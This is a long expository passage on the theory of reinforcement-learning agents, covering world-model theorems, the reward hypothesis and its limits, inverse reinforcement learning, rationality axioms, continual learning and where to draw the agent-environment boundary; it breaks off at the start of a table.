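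The thermostat with two thresholds is an example. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off, and the acceptable temperatures are whole degrees from 18 to 22. If the thermostat starts with the heating on at 18 to 21 degrees, or off at 19 to 22, it will always stay in one of those combinations of heating state and temperature. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18 to 21 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 19 to 22.

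Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and observations, as long as the agent is allowed to forget. For example, if the thermostat's sensor reads 20 while the heating is on, an ideal reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The belief attributed to the thermostat is still "18 to 21", which is less precise but correct.

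Their example of a trivial model is a doorstop, which has only one state, so its attributed belief never changes and they see no need to take it seriously. At the other extreme is a detective who eliminates suspects as evidence comes in, whose attributed beliefs would reflect real knowledge of the case. They therefore do not advise designers to start by building a model, as Conant and Ashby do. Their theorem is so general that it cannot by itself distinguish the detective from the doorstop, and they leave a measure of how trivial a model is to later work.

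### From behaviour to architecture

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If size is unlimited, the answer is no, because a lookup table could produce the same behaviour without that architecture. It is more useful to ask whether the implication holds for systems that must perform well under realistic constraints, such as limited memory or limited training examples.

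Whether competence requires a world model is a question for what Wentworth calls selection theorems, which describe the internal structure that tends to result when evolution, training or some other process selects for performance. He came to the question partly through biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalled that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, although the models they write down for it are simple dynamical ones. A selection theorem might establish when the first description is literally true.

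Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem already has this form, since it penalizes memory use as well as requiring good performance. Nayebi presents his results as selection theorems too. Besides predictive memory, he derives a kind of modularity when the tests fall into separate blocks. He also shows that, if memory is assumed to be minimal, any two agents whose regret approaches zero must draw the same distinctions between histories, up to a recoding.

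A memory can be equivalent to the posterior even if it stores the posterior in encrypted form or scatters it across a million connections. None of these theorems shows that an agent has a separate transition model, like the one in Sutton's common model, that it can use for planning and correct through learning. The recovery procedure would extract the same model from a robot that plans and from a hard-wired robot that makes the same choices, even though only the planner stores probabilities that an engineer could change.

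## Does an agent need a reward, a goal or the ability to learn?

We need a standard to judge whether a robot is competent, and in reinforcement learning that standard is usually a reward. But the robot itself doesn't necessarily need a reward, a goal or the ability to learn. The three are easy to confuse because the textbook agent learns to pursue a goal by maximising reward. A hard-wired robot can serve its owner well without learning anything, and the owner may have a goal that no reward expresses.

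### What the reward hypothesis requires

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives as reward. If this is true and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, we could build AI by building a good enough reward maximiser. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

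"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" first defines a goal without mentioning reward, as a preference between outcomes. An outcome is a finite history or a lottery over several histories, and the preference may belong to the agent or to its designer. The environment is not part of the goal and only limits which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the lottery over histories that it produces is always at least as good. The reward hypothesis is true of a goal if some reward function, with some way of discounting, ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does.

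Four of the conditions come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They apply to any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the person (or agent) prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent. Having no opinion is not allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if C fills the other 70% in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
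- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference meets these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u for which the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. This already provides a kind of reward, because a designer could set the reward at each step to the increase in u. But calculating that reward may require the entire history, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on the latest observation and action.

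A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. Let t be one step of experience, and let t·A be the lottery A with that step added at the beginning. In terms of utility, the condition is that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for every A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and γ(t) is 0.9, putting t before both reduces the advantage of A from 6 to 5.4. An earlier step can shrink a preference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it.

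Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if it has a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r is an ordinary reward function and h is the rest of the history. The proof works in both directions, so anyone who writes down a reward function has accepted all five conditions, whether or not she has thought about them.

### Preferences that no reward captures

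A simple task can violate the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no ordinary reward function can express some tasks. In an example adapted from the paper, a robot passes through two doorways and should keep left at one and right at the other, in either order. At the second doorway, it should therefore earn more for choosing the side it didn't choose at the first. A reward that depends only on the current doorway and action can't do this because it has no memory of the first choice. Letting the reward depend on that choice too fixes the problem.

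Memory is no help when a preference violates independence. Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point to a famous case that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In its usual form, a person chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Lottery | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
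| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose A, because it is certain, and then D, because 10% is nearly as good as 11% and the prize is much larger. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of the three amounts. Choosing A over B means that u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, which simplifies to

0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅

Choosing D over C means that 0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.89u₀ + 0.11u₁, which simplifies to

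0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁

No three numbers satisfy both inequalities, so if only the money matters, no expected sum of rewards produces these choices. Within each pair, the two lotteries have the same outcome in 89% of cases. That outcome is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second, which is the only difference between the pairs. Independence requires people to ignore this shared outcome when they choose.

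Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just getting nothing. If these count as different outcomes, a reward can produce both choices. But if we can describe outcomes more finely whenever a preference violates independence, independence no longer rules out any preferences.

Limits on risk are a more practical problem. Suppose the can-collecting robot can search all day, which brings in 20 cans with a 20% chance of needing a rescue, or wait all day, which brings in 10 cans with no risk. Its owner wants as many cans as possible, but will accept at most a 10% chance of a rescue. The best policy is to toss a coin each morning, which gives 15 cans on average and a risk of exactly 10%. Under any reward function, the coin toss is worth the average of searching and waiting, so it can never be better than both. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits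 can violate both independence and continuity. Hamidi and Deacon think that many biological goals have this form, because temperature, acidity and other bodily variables have lethal limits, and an animal has to keep them within those limits rather than maximise them.

### The case for reward

A defender of reward can question whether the owner's goal makes sense. When the coin comes up heads, the robot spends the day doing something she wouldn't let it do every day. She could instead give it a reward that subtracts a fixed number of cans for each rescue. If she subtracts 50, searching is worth 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 10 cans, the same as waiting. If she subtracts more, the robot should wait, and if she subtracts less, it should search. To set this reward, she has to decide how many cans it is worth giving up to avoid a rescue, which she doesn't have to do if she sets a limit.

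Bowling and colleagues similarly discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. With several separate rewards, a designer can express more goals than with one, but each extra goal violates at least one condition. They also distinguish goals from behaviour. People who choose A and D in Allais's example may be making a mistake, and the hypothesis is about what people are trying to achieve, not how well they pursue it.

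Reward is also very flexible. The theorem covers discounted totals, long-run averages and tasks that end. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward from any preference that meets the conditions. Even Abel and colleagues, who list the hypothesis as a dogma, say it hardly counts as one. They want researchers to know what they give up when they write down a reward, and to stay open to other ways of expressing goals.

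This defence seems strong for independence and weaker for completeness. Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast in the same currency. A person may have no answer even after careful thought, but any reward function will still place both on a single scale. Reward is therefore the best general way available to express goals that someone is willing to make complete and consistent, but this doesn't show that every goal is complete and consistent.

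The definition of an agent does not require a reward, since an agent function needs only actions and observations. Analysing optimal behaviour requires some way to rank outcomes. A reward is the most convenient way, but Richens and colleagues proved their theorem about world models using goals instead. An agent can also be competent without receiving a reward, as the hard-wired robot is when it collects cans.

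### Goals and the reward of zero

Many definitions say that an agent is a system with a goal, but finding a reward function that explains a system's behaviour does not show that the system has a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for such reward functions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward of zero everywhere is always one of them. Every policy then earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including that of a switch stuck at "off" or a robot that chooses its actions by rolling dice.

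Excluding the zero reward does not solve the problem. If the hard-wired robot earns 1 whenever it takes the action its circuits are wired to produce and 0 otherwise, its policy is the only optimal one. A reward can be defined this way for any deterministic policy, but the "goal" it provides just restates the behaviour.

Allowing only simple rewards can make things worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, derives Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal when rewards depend only on the state. In every state, the policy's action must lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those that follow any other action.

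A reward for battery level alone fits the sensible policy "search when high, recharge when low" only if the robot's actions make no difference to its reward. With a high battery, searching may drain it and waiting can't, so searching is optimal only if a low battery is at least as valuable as a high one. With a low battery, recharging fills it and waiting doesn't, so recharging is optimal only if a high battery is at least as valuable as a low one. The two values must therefore be equal, which is possible only if both states give the same reward. The policy actually makes sense because of the cans the robot collects, which depend on its action as well as the state.

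Researchers therefore have to add assumptions. One common approach is to prefer rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume an agent that also values randomness in its choices, so it takes better actions more often but not every time. An observer can then infer from the frequencies how much better one action is than another. They prove that if such an agent acts on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. But the result assumes that the system is maximising a reward in this particular way, so it can be used to identify a system's goal only if the system has one.

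It follows that "has a goal" cannot just mean "behaves optimally for some reward", because everything does. A useful definition has to specify in advance which rewards count, or require the proposed goal to predict something new. Suppose an engineer tells the planning robot that waiting now brings in three cans per step, more than searching does. The goal of collecting cans predicts that the robot will switch to waiting, while a reward of zero predicts nothing. (Whether such a goal belongs to the robot or to the observer's description of it is a further question.)

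### Deriving a rational agent from its choices

In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) avoid this problem by fixing the payoffs and asking whether the agent's choices are consistent. They consider every possible bet on an uncertain event. With two outcomes, the bet (3, −2) pays 3 if the first occurs and costs 2 if the second does. A rational agent must meet four conditions:

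- It finds every bet acceptable, rejectable or both.
- A bet is acceptable exactly when the opposite side of it is rejectable.
- Combining acceptable bets, or multiplying their stakes, gives another acceptable bet.
- A bet that cannot lose is acceptable, and a bet that is certain to lose is not.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent behaves as if it assigned a probability to each outcome, accepting every bet with a positive expected payoff and rejecting every bet with a negative one. If it is indifferent to (3, −2), its probability for the first outcome must be 0.4, because 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. An agent that accepts both (4, −5) and (−5, 4) breaks the rules, because the two bets together lose 1 whatever happens.

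Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this test excludes trivial systems. A switch that always refuses turns down (1, 1), a guaranteed gain, and a switch that always accepts takes (−1, −1), a guaranteed loss. Because the payoffs are fixed, no choice of reward can justify either decision. However, the test requires the agent to have an answer to every bet. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities. To choose between two pizza companies with the same food and prices, the agent only needs to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time.

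The argument extends to sequences of actions if choosing a whole policy counts as a single decision. Strictly rational agents then have the general form of AIXI, although their weights for the possible environments need not depend on program length. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, later relaxed the second condition so that an agent could accept both sides of a bet. Such an agent behaves as if it had several sets of probabilities, and accepts a bet if any set gives a positive expected payoff.

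This makes the agent an optimist. Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another returns between 0.2 and 0.85, with every value in each range equally likely. The strict agent takes the first option because its average is 0.75, while the other's is only 0.525. The optimist tries the second because it might return 0.85. That is a poor choice if the agent chooses only once, but it may lead to better results over a long series of choices, where the agent can find out how good an option is only by trying it.

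Sunehag and Hutter assume that both kinds of agent have a goal. They start with rewards and derive probabilities, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern start with probabilities and derive utilities. Sunehag and Hutter's theorems describe what consistent pursuit of a reward involves, but they don't explain why a system should have a reward.

Some writers, such as Franklin and Graesser, include a goal in the definition of an agent, but the agent function doesn't require one. Judging one agent better than another does require a goal or some other standard. So does judging an agent competent, but the standard can belong to someone else. The hard-wired robot is competent at collecting cans even though it stores no information about what cans are worth.

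### A learning algorithm is one fixed function

A function that never changes can describe an agent that learns. Suppose an agent tries each of two levers once and from then on pulls whichever gave the larger reward. Anyone watching would say that it learned which lever was better, but the designer fixed the whole rule before the first pull, including what to do after each possible result. Q-learning also uses a fixed formula to revise its estimates.

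Sunehag and Hutter's account of learning has the same structure. Suppose red and blue compete in two races, and an agent's choices imply these probabilities:

| | Red wins second race | Blue wins second race |
|---|---|---|
| Red wins first race | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Blue wins first race | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Someone offers the agent a bet on the second race that pays 1 if red wins and costs 2 if blue wins. Before the first race, red's chance of winning the second is 0.6, so the bet is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the agent rejects it. If red wins the first race, its chance of winning the second rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The bet is now worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the agent accepts it. Although its answer changed, the agent used the same rule for accepting bets both times. Before the first race, it would have accepted the same bet on condition that red won that race.

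### Agents that never settle

Abel and colleagues define learning relative to a basis, the set of agents that a learner seems to switch between. In their notation, a learning rule σ picks a member of the basis after each history h:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

This description fits every agent for some choice of basis, so it is more informative to ask whether the switching ever stops. An agent reaches the basis if, after some history that could occur, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. If this can never happen, the agent is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learning agents in this sense.

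For example, suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and there is a 0.1% chance that they swap before each pull. Let the basis contain "always left" and "always right", each of which averages 0.5 per pull in the long run. An agent that repeats its choice after a win and changes it after a loss averages 0.999, which is the best possible because no agent can predict the swaps. An agent that settled on one lever would fall back to 0.5, so all the best agents keep switching and the problem is continual. If the basis also includes the rule "repeat after a win, change after a loss", the problem is no longer continual, because one of the best agents is now in the basis.

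Abel and colleagues tested a larger problem of this type, in which the environment switched at random among ten MDPs, again with a 0.1% chance at each step. One version of Q-learning kept a constant step size of 0.1, while another gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size, which kept learning, received more reward on average. Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising, and the experiment is better seen as an illustration of their definition than as evidence for it.

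They also prove that no member of the basis is optimal in a continual problem. Unless every available agent is either optimal or already in the basis, some other basis makes the same problem non-continual. In response to the concern that this might make the definition arbitrary, Abel and colleagues argue that any definition of learning probably needs some reference point, and that engineers rarely choose theirs freely. For example, if an agent uses a neural network of a certain size, the natural basis contains every possible setting of its weights, and the learning rule is the method that adjusts them. This is a good answer for a system whose design we know, but it helps less with an animal, because we can't look up the basis it evolved with.

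The definition of an agent does not require learning, and we can prove a great deal about agents that always follow the same simple rule. Competence does sometimes imply learning. If the environment keeps changing and no member of the basis can cope alone, an agent must keep switching to do well. But this requires only that its behaviour depend on the past in the right way, which a fixed table of responses could achieve without a separate mechanism for learning.

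### The reply from evolution

Abel and colleagues' *Three Dogmas* recommends treating learning as adaptation instead of the search for a solution. Hamidi and Deacon object that this leaves adaptation undefined, and they draw a definition from evolution. They think adaptation combines a process that improves performance at a known objective with one that produces variety without any objective. In the second process, organisms move into new niches and reshape their surroundings, and anything good enough to survive can persist.

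Evolution normally works across generations and reinforcement learning within a lifetime, but Hamidi and Deacon argue that selection can also work within a lifetime. For example, the immune system produces cells with partly random receptors and selects those that recognise an invader, even one the animal's ancestors never encountered. Some researchers have proposed that the brain similarly copies, varies and selects patterns of activity. These proposals about the brain are still hypotheses, and Hamidi and Deacon describe their own account of learning as largely conceptual.

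They also argue that evolution undermines the completeness condition for rewards, because grass and grasshoppers survive in such different ways that no one can say which is better. This is less convincing than their point about lethal limits. Completeness applies to the preferences of a single agent, so the difficulty of ranking grass against grasshoppers does not show that either has incomplete preferences. A pass-or-fail test of survival even gives a complete ranking, in which all survivors tie and rank above the rest.

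Evolution can help explain an animal's rewards. An animal finds food rewarding because its body has to keep certain variables near set points that natural selection shaped. But Hamidi and Deacon hold that evolution cannot explain agency itself, because selection can only act on things that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for the origin of such things in thermodynamics. A living cell uses energy to preserve the conditions for its own survival, unlike a candle flame, which burns up the wax that sustains it.

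Their model of the transition, autogenesis, couples two chemical processes. In one, catalysts help produce each other, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. The catalysts also produce the material for the container, which keeps them together and is rebuilt after damage. Hamidi and Deacon see this as a minimal self that can succeed or fail at persisting. They concede that they have not shown how a similar process could start evolution in a brain. They also concede that it would not be enough to explain human agency, but claim that any theory of agency needs it.

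On this view, a system that gets its reward from an engineer hardly has agency of its own, so an agent must by definition maintain itself. Neither AIXI nor a Q-learning robot would then be an agent in the full sense. This definition is coherent, but the theorems about memory, regret and world models apply to these systems whether or not they maintain themselves.

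## Where to draw the line between agent and environment

A theorem about memory, regret or world models assumes an interface between agent and environment, so someone must first decide which parts of a system belong to the agent. Reinforcement learning usually puts the boundary inside a robot's body, though the body's surface may seem the obvious place for it.

### The limit of absolute control

Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the usual rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. A robot's motors, joints and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The can-collecting robot example follows this rule, since the battery's charge is the entire state of the environment even though the battery is inside the robot's body.

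The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find the task hard, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes. In one of their exercises, a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, torques on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, and leave the answer to the reader. In practice, a designer fixes the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards. One robot can contain several agents, each with its own boundary. If one agent decides to search for cans and another steers the wheels, the decision to search is part of the state that the steering agent faces.

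Taken literally, the rule leaves very little inside the agent. Researchers normally count a Q-learning robot's table of estimates as part of the agent, but the robot can't set the table to arbitrary values. Its experience and update formula determine them. The rule works better as advice about what to count as an action. If "open the door" can fail, the agent's action is "try to open the door", and the environment determines whether the door opens.

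### Where the reward comes from

The same rule puts the source of reward outside the agent, even though an animal presumably computes its rewards inside its own body. Sutton and Barto put it there because the reward defines the task. If the can-collecting robot could set its reward to any number, it would have no reason to collect cans.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains how a reward can be inside the animal but outside the agent. In this account, which he developed with Singh and other colleagues, the agent is only the component of an organism that handles reward-based learning. Its environment consists of the world around the organism (the external environment) and everything else inside the organism (the internal environment), including a critic that converts states into reward signals. Some of the agent's actions, such as releasing a hormone,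 may happen entirely inside the body.

Barto distinguishes a reward, such as a glass of water, from the reward signal that the critic produces. The same glass of water can produce a strong signal in a thirsty animal and a weak one in an animal that has just drunk. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) similarly argues that some states of the environment are more favourable than others, given the agent's goals and current internal state, but that the environment does not "give" rewards.

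Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. Those tested after eating ran more slowly at once, before they could learn that the food had become less rewarding. If hunger is part of the internal environment's state, it can affect the agent's decisions directly.

This account may also explain why LeCun puts a fixed cost inside the agent while Sutton puts the reward outside. If LeCun's agent is the whole organism and Sutton's is one component of it, both descriptions could fit the same machine.

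Drawing the line inside the organism also allows the organism and the agent to have different measures of success. Singh and colleagues searched through possible reward functions in simulation, scoring each by the evolutionary fitness of the agents that learned from it across several environments. Fitness here belongs to the organism, while the agent learns only from its reward signal. Rewarding behaviour that is useful almost everywhere could produce fitter agents than a narrower reward.

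### One program, two optimal value functions

The boundary can be just as unclear in software. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that if a program is a single series of instructions, it may not be obvious which lines are the agent and which are the environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that moving the boundary can change the results of a mathematical analysis even when the program stays the same.

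Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can treat the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal value function, Q\*, may change. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. If two different screens shrink to the same small image, Q\* can give them different values when the state is the full screen, but must give them the same values when the state is the small image.

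In Jiang's simplest example, two contexts, A and B, are equally likely. The only action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and then the task ends. The learner can't distinguish A from B, and its only candidate value function always predicts 0.5.

| | The agent merges A and B | The environment merges A and B |
|---|---|---|
| What the environment presents | A or B | always the same context |
| Reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 1 or 0 at random |
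| Q\* | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Candidate's mean squared distance from Q\* | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed expected reward | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The guarantee in the last row comes from a standard type of bound:

v(learned policy) ≥ v\* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here v\* is the best possible expected reward, which is 0.5 under both boundaries. C measures how thoroughly the data cover the available actions and is 1 because there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data or imperfect fitting, which Jiang sets to zero. ε_approx is the smallest mean squared distance between any candidate and Q\*. If the environment merges the contexts, ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. If the agent merges them, the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below zero.

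The learner receives the same data in both cases and always earns 0.5 on average. A simpler version of the theorem assumes realizability, which means that Q\* is among the candidates. This assumption holds under one boundary and fails under the other. The term ε_approx is meant to allow for such failures, but it also depends on the boundary.

Even v\* can change in other problems. Jiang's "boundary 0", an extreme choice, treats every random event as decided in advance and stored in the environment's starting state. Q\* then describes an agent that can see all those decisions. For example, the can-collecting robot would know whether its next search would drain the battery, so it could search on a low battery when that was safe and recharge otherwise. This policy would raise the value of a full battery from 16.9 to about 17.8, so v\* is at least that high under this boundary. The actual robot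 can't follow the policy because it can't know the outcome of a search in advance.

A poorly chosen boundary can also make an expert's demonstrations useless. Suppose a player chooses a route and then presses one of two buttons, only one of which wins. The route affects how often the left button wins. An expert who can see which button wins will always press it, so she has no reason to prefer one route over another. A learner who can't see this should take the route where the left button wins most often and then press it, but the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal which route that is. Jiang notes that a similar mismatch can occur when a program plans by copying a game's entire memory, including its random number generator, and then trains a network to imitate the plans from the screen alone.

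### A guarantee that does not depend on the boundary

Jiang's alternative is to state assumptions only in terms of the candidate functions' predictions, averaged over data that could arise naturally. These averages are the same wherever the boundary is. For one-step tasks like the example, he replaces Q\* with a "valid" candidate f\* that meets two conditions:

- Whichever candidate chooses the actions, the average prediction of f\* equals the average reward.
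- For any candidate f, the squared error of f on the collected data exceeds that of f\* by exactly the average of (f − f\*)².

The function that always predicts 0.5 meets both conditions in the example, whichever side merges the contexts. Its average prediction equals the average reward, and its squared error is 0.25. A second candidate that always predicts 0.6 would have a squared error of 0.26. The difference is 0.01, which is 0.1², as the second condition requires.

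Jiang shows why the second condition matters by changing the reward to 0.5 in both contexts. One candidate now predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and the other predicts 0.6 in both. Only the first has the right average, but its squared error is 0.25, while the other's is 0.01. A learner that minimises squared error will therefore choose the wrong candidate, a case the second condition rules out.

Jiang also assumes that if two candidates nearly agree on the collected data, they nearly agree on the data that any candidate's policy would produce. With C now measuring how far the two kinds of disagreement can differ, he proves that

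v(learned policy) ≥ v(policy of f\*) − 2√(Cε)

The guarantee in the two-context example is now 0.5 under both boundaries. If Q\* is among the candidates under any boundary, a valid f\* exists under every boundary. The learner competes with the policy of f\*, which earns at least as much as any policy based on one of the candidates.

He extends this to tasks with many steps by analysing Fitted Q-Iteration, the method on which DQN is based. In each round it fits a new function to the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the previous function. For every candidate, Jiang now requires another candidate that is valid for this combined target. After k rounds, the learned policy falls short of the policy of f\* by at most

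(2/(1 − γ)) × (√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γ^k V_max)

where V_max is the largest possible return. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, then V_max is 10, and after 100 rounds the last term contributes only about 0.005 to the bound. But guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 still requires Cε to be below about 0.000025. Like Dong and colleagues' regret bound, this is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting performance.

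The assumptions are also demanding, since someone would have to check them for every candidate function and all the data those candidates could produce. Jiang admits that his general criterion for a boundary-invariant analysis is not fully rigorous, and leaves problems that only approximately meet the assumptions to later work. The guarantee can also be unimpressive, because the best policy the candidates can represent may be poor. Jiang does not recommend abandoning boundary-dependent analyses, since their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

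### Why ordinary data cannot test realizability

In his Proposition 10, Jiang proves that a learner cannot always tell from ordinary data whether Q\* is among its candidates. The proof uses a task with one action and a huge number of equally likely contexts. The only candidate function always predicts 0.5, and nature chooses between two cases with equal probability:

- The reward is a fresh coin toss every time. The expected reward is 0.5 in every context, so the candidate is exactly right.
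- Nature tosses a coin once for each context and fixes its reward permanently at 1 or 0. The candidate is then wrong by 0.5 in every context.

Unless some context appears twice, both cases produce data that look like a series of fair coin tosses. With a billion contexts and 1,000 observations, the chance of any repetition is about 0.05%, so no algorithm can guess the right case much more than half the time. More data would help, but for any fixed amount of data, the learner will still fail if the number of contexts is large enough.

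The proof fails if the learner can return to the same context. If a fresh coin toss decided each reward, a context would give the same reward ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 512, so such a run would be evidence against coin tosses. A simulator allows this test because it can restore a saved state, but someone must decide what to save, which is another choice of boundary. Copying the simulator's whole memory reproduces the future exactly, while replaying the same observations and actions from the beginning may not.

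Jiang's replacement assumptions avoid this problem because they concern averages over the data, which a learner can estimate without seeing the same context twice. However, checking every average the assumptions require may take too much computation.

### The stick and the notebook

The boundary can also move beyond the body. A familiar example in philosophy is a blind person who finds her way with a stick. Her observations are pressures on her palm if the boundary is at her hand, and contacts with the pavement if it is at the tip of the stick. A practised user may pay attention to the pavement rather than her palm, which seems to favour the tip. Sutton and Barto's rule puts the stick outside the agent because it can slip, but her hand can slip too, so the rule gives no reason to treat them differently.

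Clark and Chalmers made a similar argument about memory in 1998. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers its address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook is always available, it does the same job as Inga's memory and is equally part of Otto's mind. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) recounts the main objections, both from Adams and Aizawa. One is that interacting closely with an object doesn't make it part of you. The other is that a notebook contains only "dead symbols", which lack whatever makes a process cognitive.

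A model of Otto as an agent can put his notebook on either side of the boundary between agent and environment. If the notebook is part of the environment, writing in it is an action, reading it is an observation, and Otto has a poor memory but a good policy for taking notes. If the notebook is part of Otto, he remembers the museum's address. Both models predict the same route to the museum, so his route can't show which boundary is right.

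*Extended Intelligence* (2022) proposes a test for which parts of the context to include in the agent. The test starts with the smallest system that has the disposition to perform a task, and excludes anything in the context that is also present across other types of task. Oxygen is excluded because a person needs it for every task. Otto's notebook would seem to be part of the agent when he is looking for the museum. The boundary therefore depends on the task, and the paper acknowledges that some vagueness may remain.

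The same question arises for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares Otto's notebook to the harness, the software around a model, and notes that a system can have abilities that the model alone lacks. For example, models failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably with added steps for explicit reasoning and verification. So whether "the agent" can play Hanabi may depend on whether we count the harness as part of it.

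In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) keep memory aids outside the agent and measure how much internal capacity they save. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. For instance, a reader who sees a page corner she folded can be certain that she previously saw the page unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without losing any information about the next observation.

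In experiments by Martin and colleagues, agents learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Some could see the shortest path marked on the ground, while others saw only faint noise. A simple Q-learning agent with 16 weights per action earned more total reward with the path than a similar agent with 64 weights earned without it. By their definition, the smaller agent had externalised memory. But this path was there from the start, so it worked more like a signpost than a record of the agent's past. Another experiment, which generated the path while the agent explored, is closer to Otto's notebook.

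Harutyunyan raised the underlying question in her 2020 essay *What is an agent?*, which Abel and colleagues cite on the boundary. In their later paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues treat the boundary as part of what an agent works on. They are interested in "spatial" actions, which organise the environment so that the agent can act in it more easily. For example, people arrange a desk before starting work, and expert Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen instead of mentally.

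Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that agents would not need to organise their surroundings if the current state already contained everything relevant to the future. When it does not, they think reward maximisation is an inadequate explanation, because spatial actions bring reward only later and ordinary learning methods have trouble connecting the two. They therefore propose a second drive, coherence, towards a good fit between agent and environment. They sketch a way to express it using complex numbers, but leave the full theory to later work. Such actions are hard to learn, but that doesn't show that they serve a different goal. A robot that reorganises a storeroom to collect cans faster may still be maximising reward, even if it would take a long time to discover the strategy.

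### A boundary that moves with experience

If the boundary marks the limit of control, it should move as an agent gains control. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) proposes that the distinction between actions and observations can change as the agent comes to control and understand more of its environment. Gupta uses these shifts to define what it means to build knowledge and to describe how reinforcement learning and planning interact.

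A beginning driver, for example, chooses how far to turn the wheel and then observes where the car goes. Once she is experienced, "move into the left lane" can be a single action, so the car's position in the road becomes something she chooses rather than something she observes. Similarly, in the OaK architecture, after a robot learns an option for docking at its base, its planner can treat docking as one step.

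However, the new control is never quite complete. If the left lane is blocked, the driver has to go back to smaller movements of the wheel. It seems better to add larger actions to the original interface than to replace it. We can then compare histories from before and after the change to measure whether the agent has improved.

### Which quantities survive a change of boundary?

Moving the boundary changes how we describe the system without changing the system itself. If an engineer stops shrinking the game screen, the system does change, because the network receives more information and may play better. The table below covers only changes in how the system is described.

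| Quantity | Same under every boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return of a fixed way of behaving, measured from the start | yes | anyone can estimate it by averaging complete runs |
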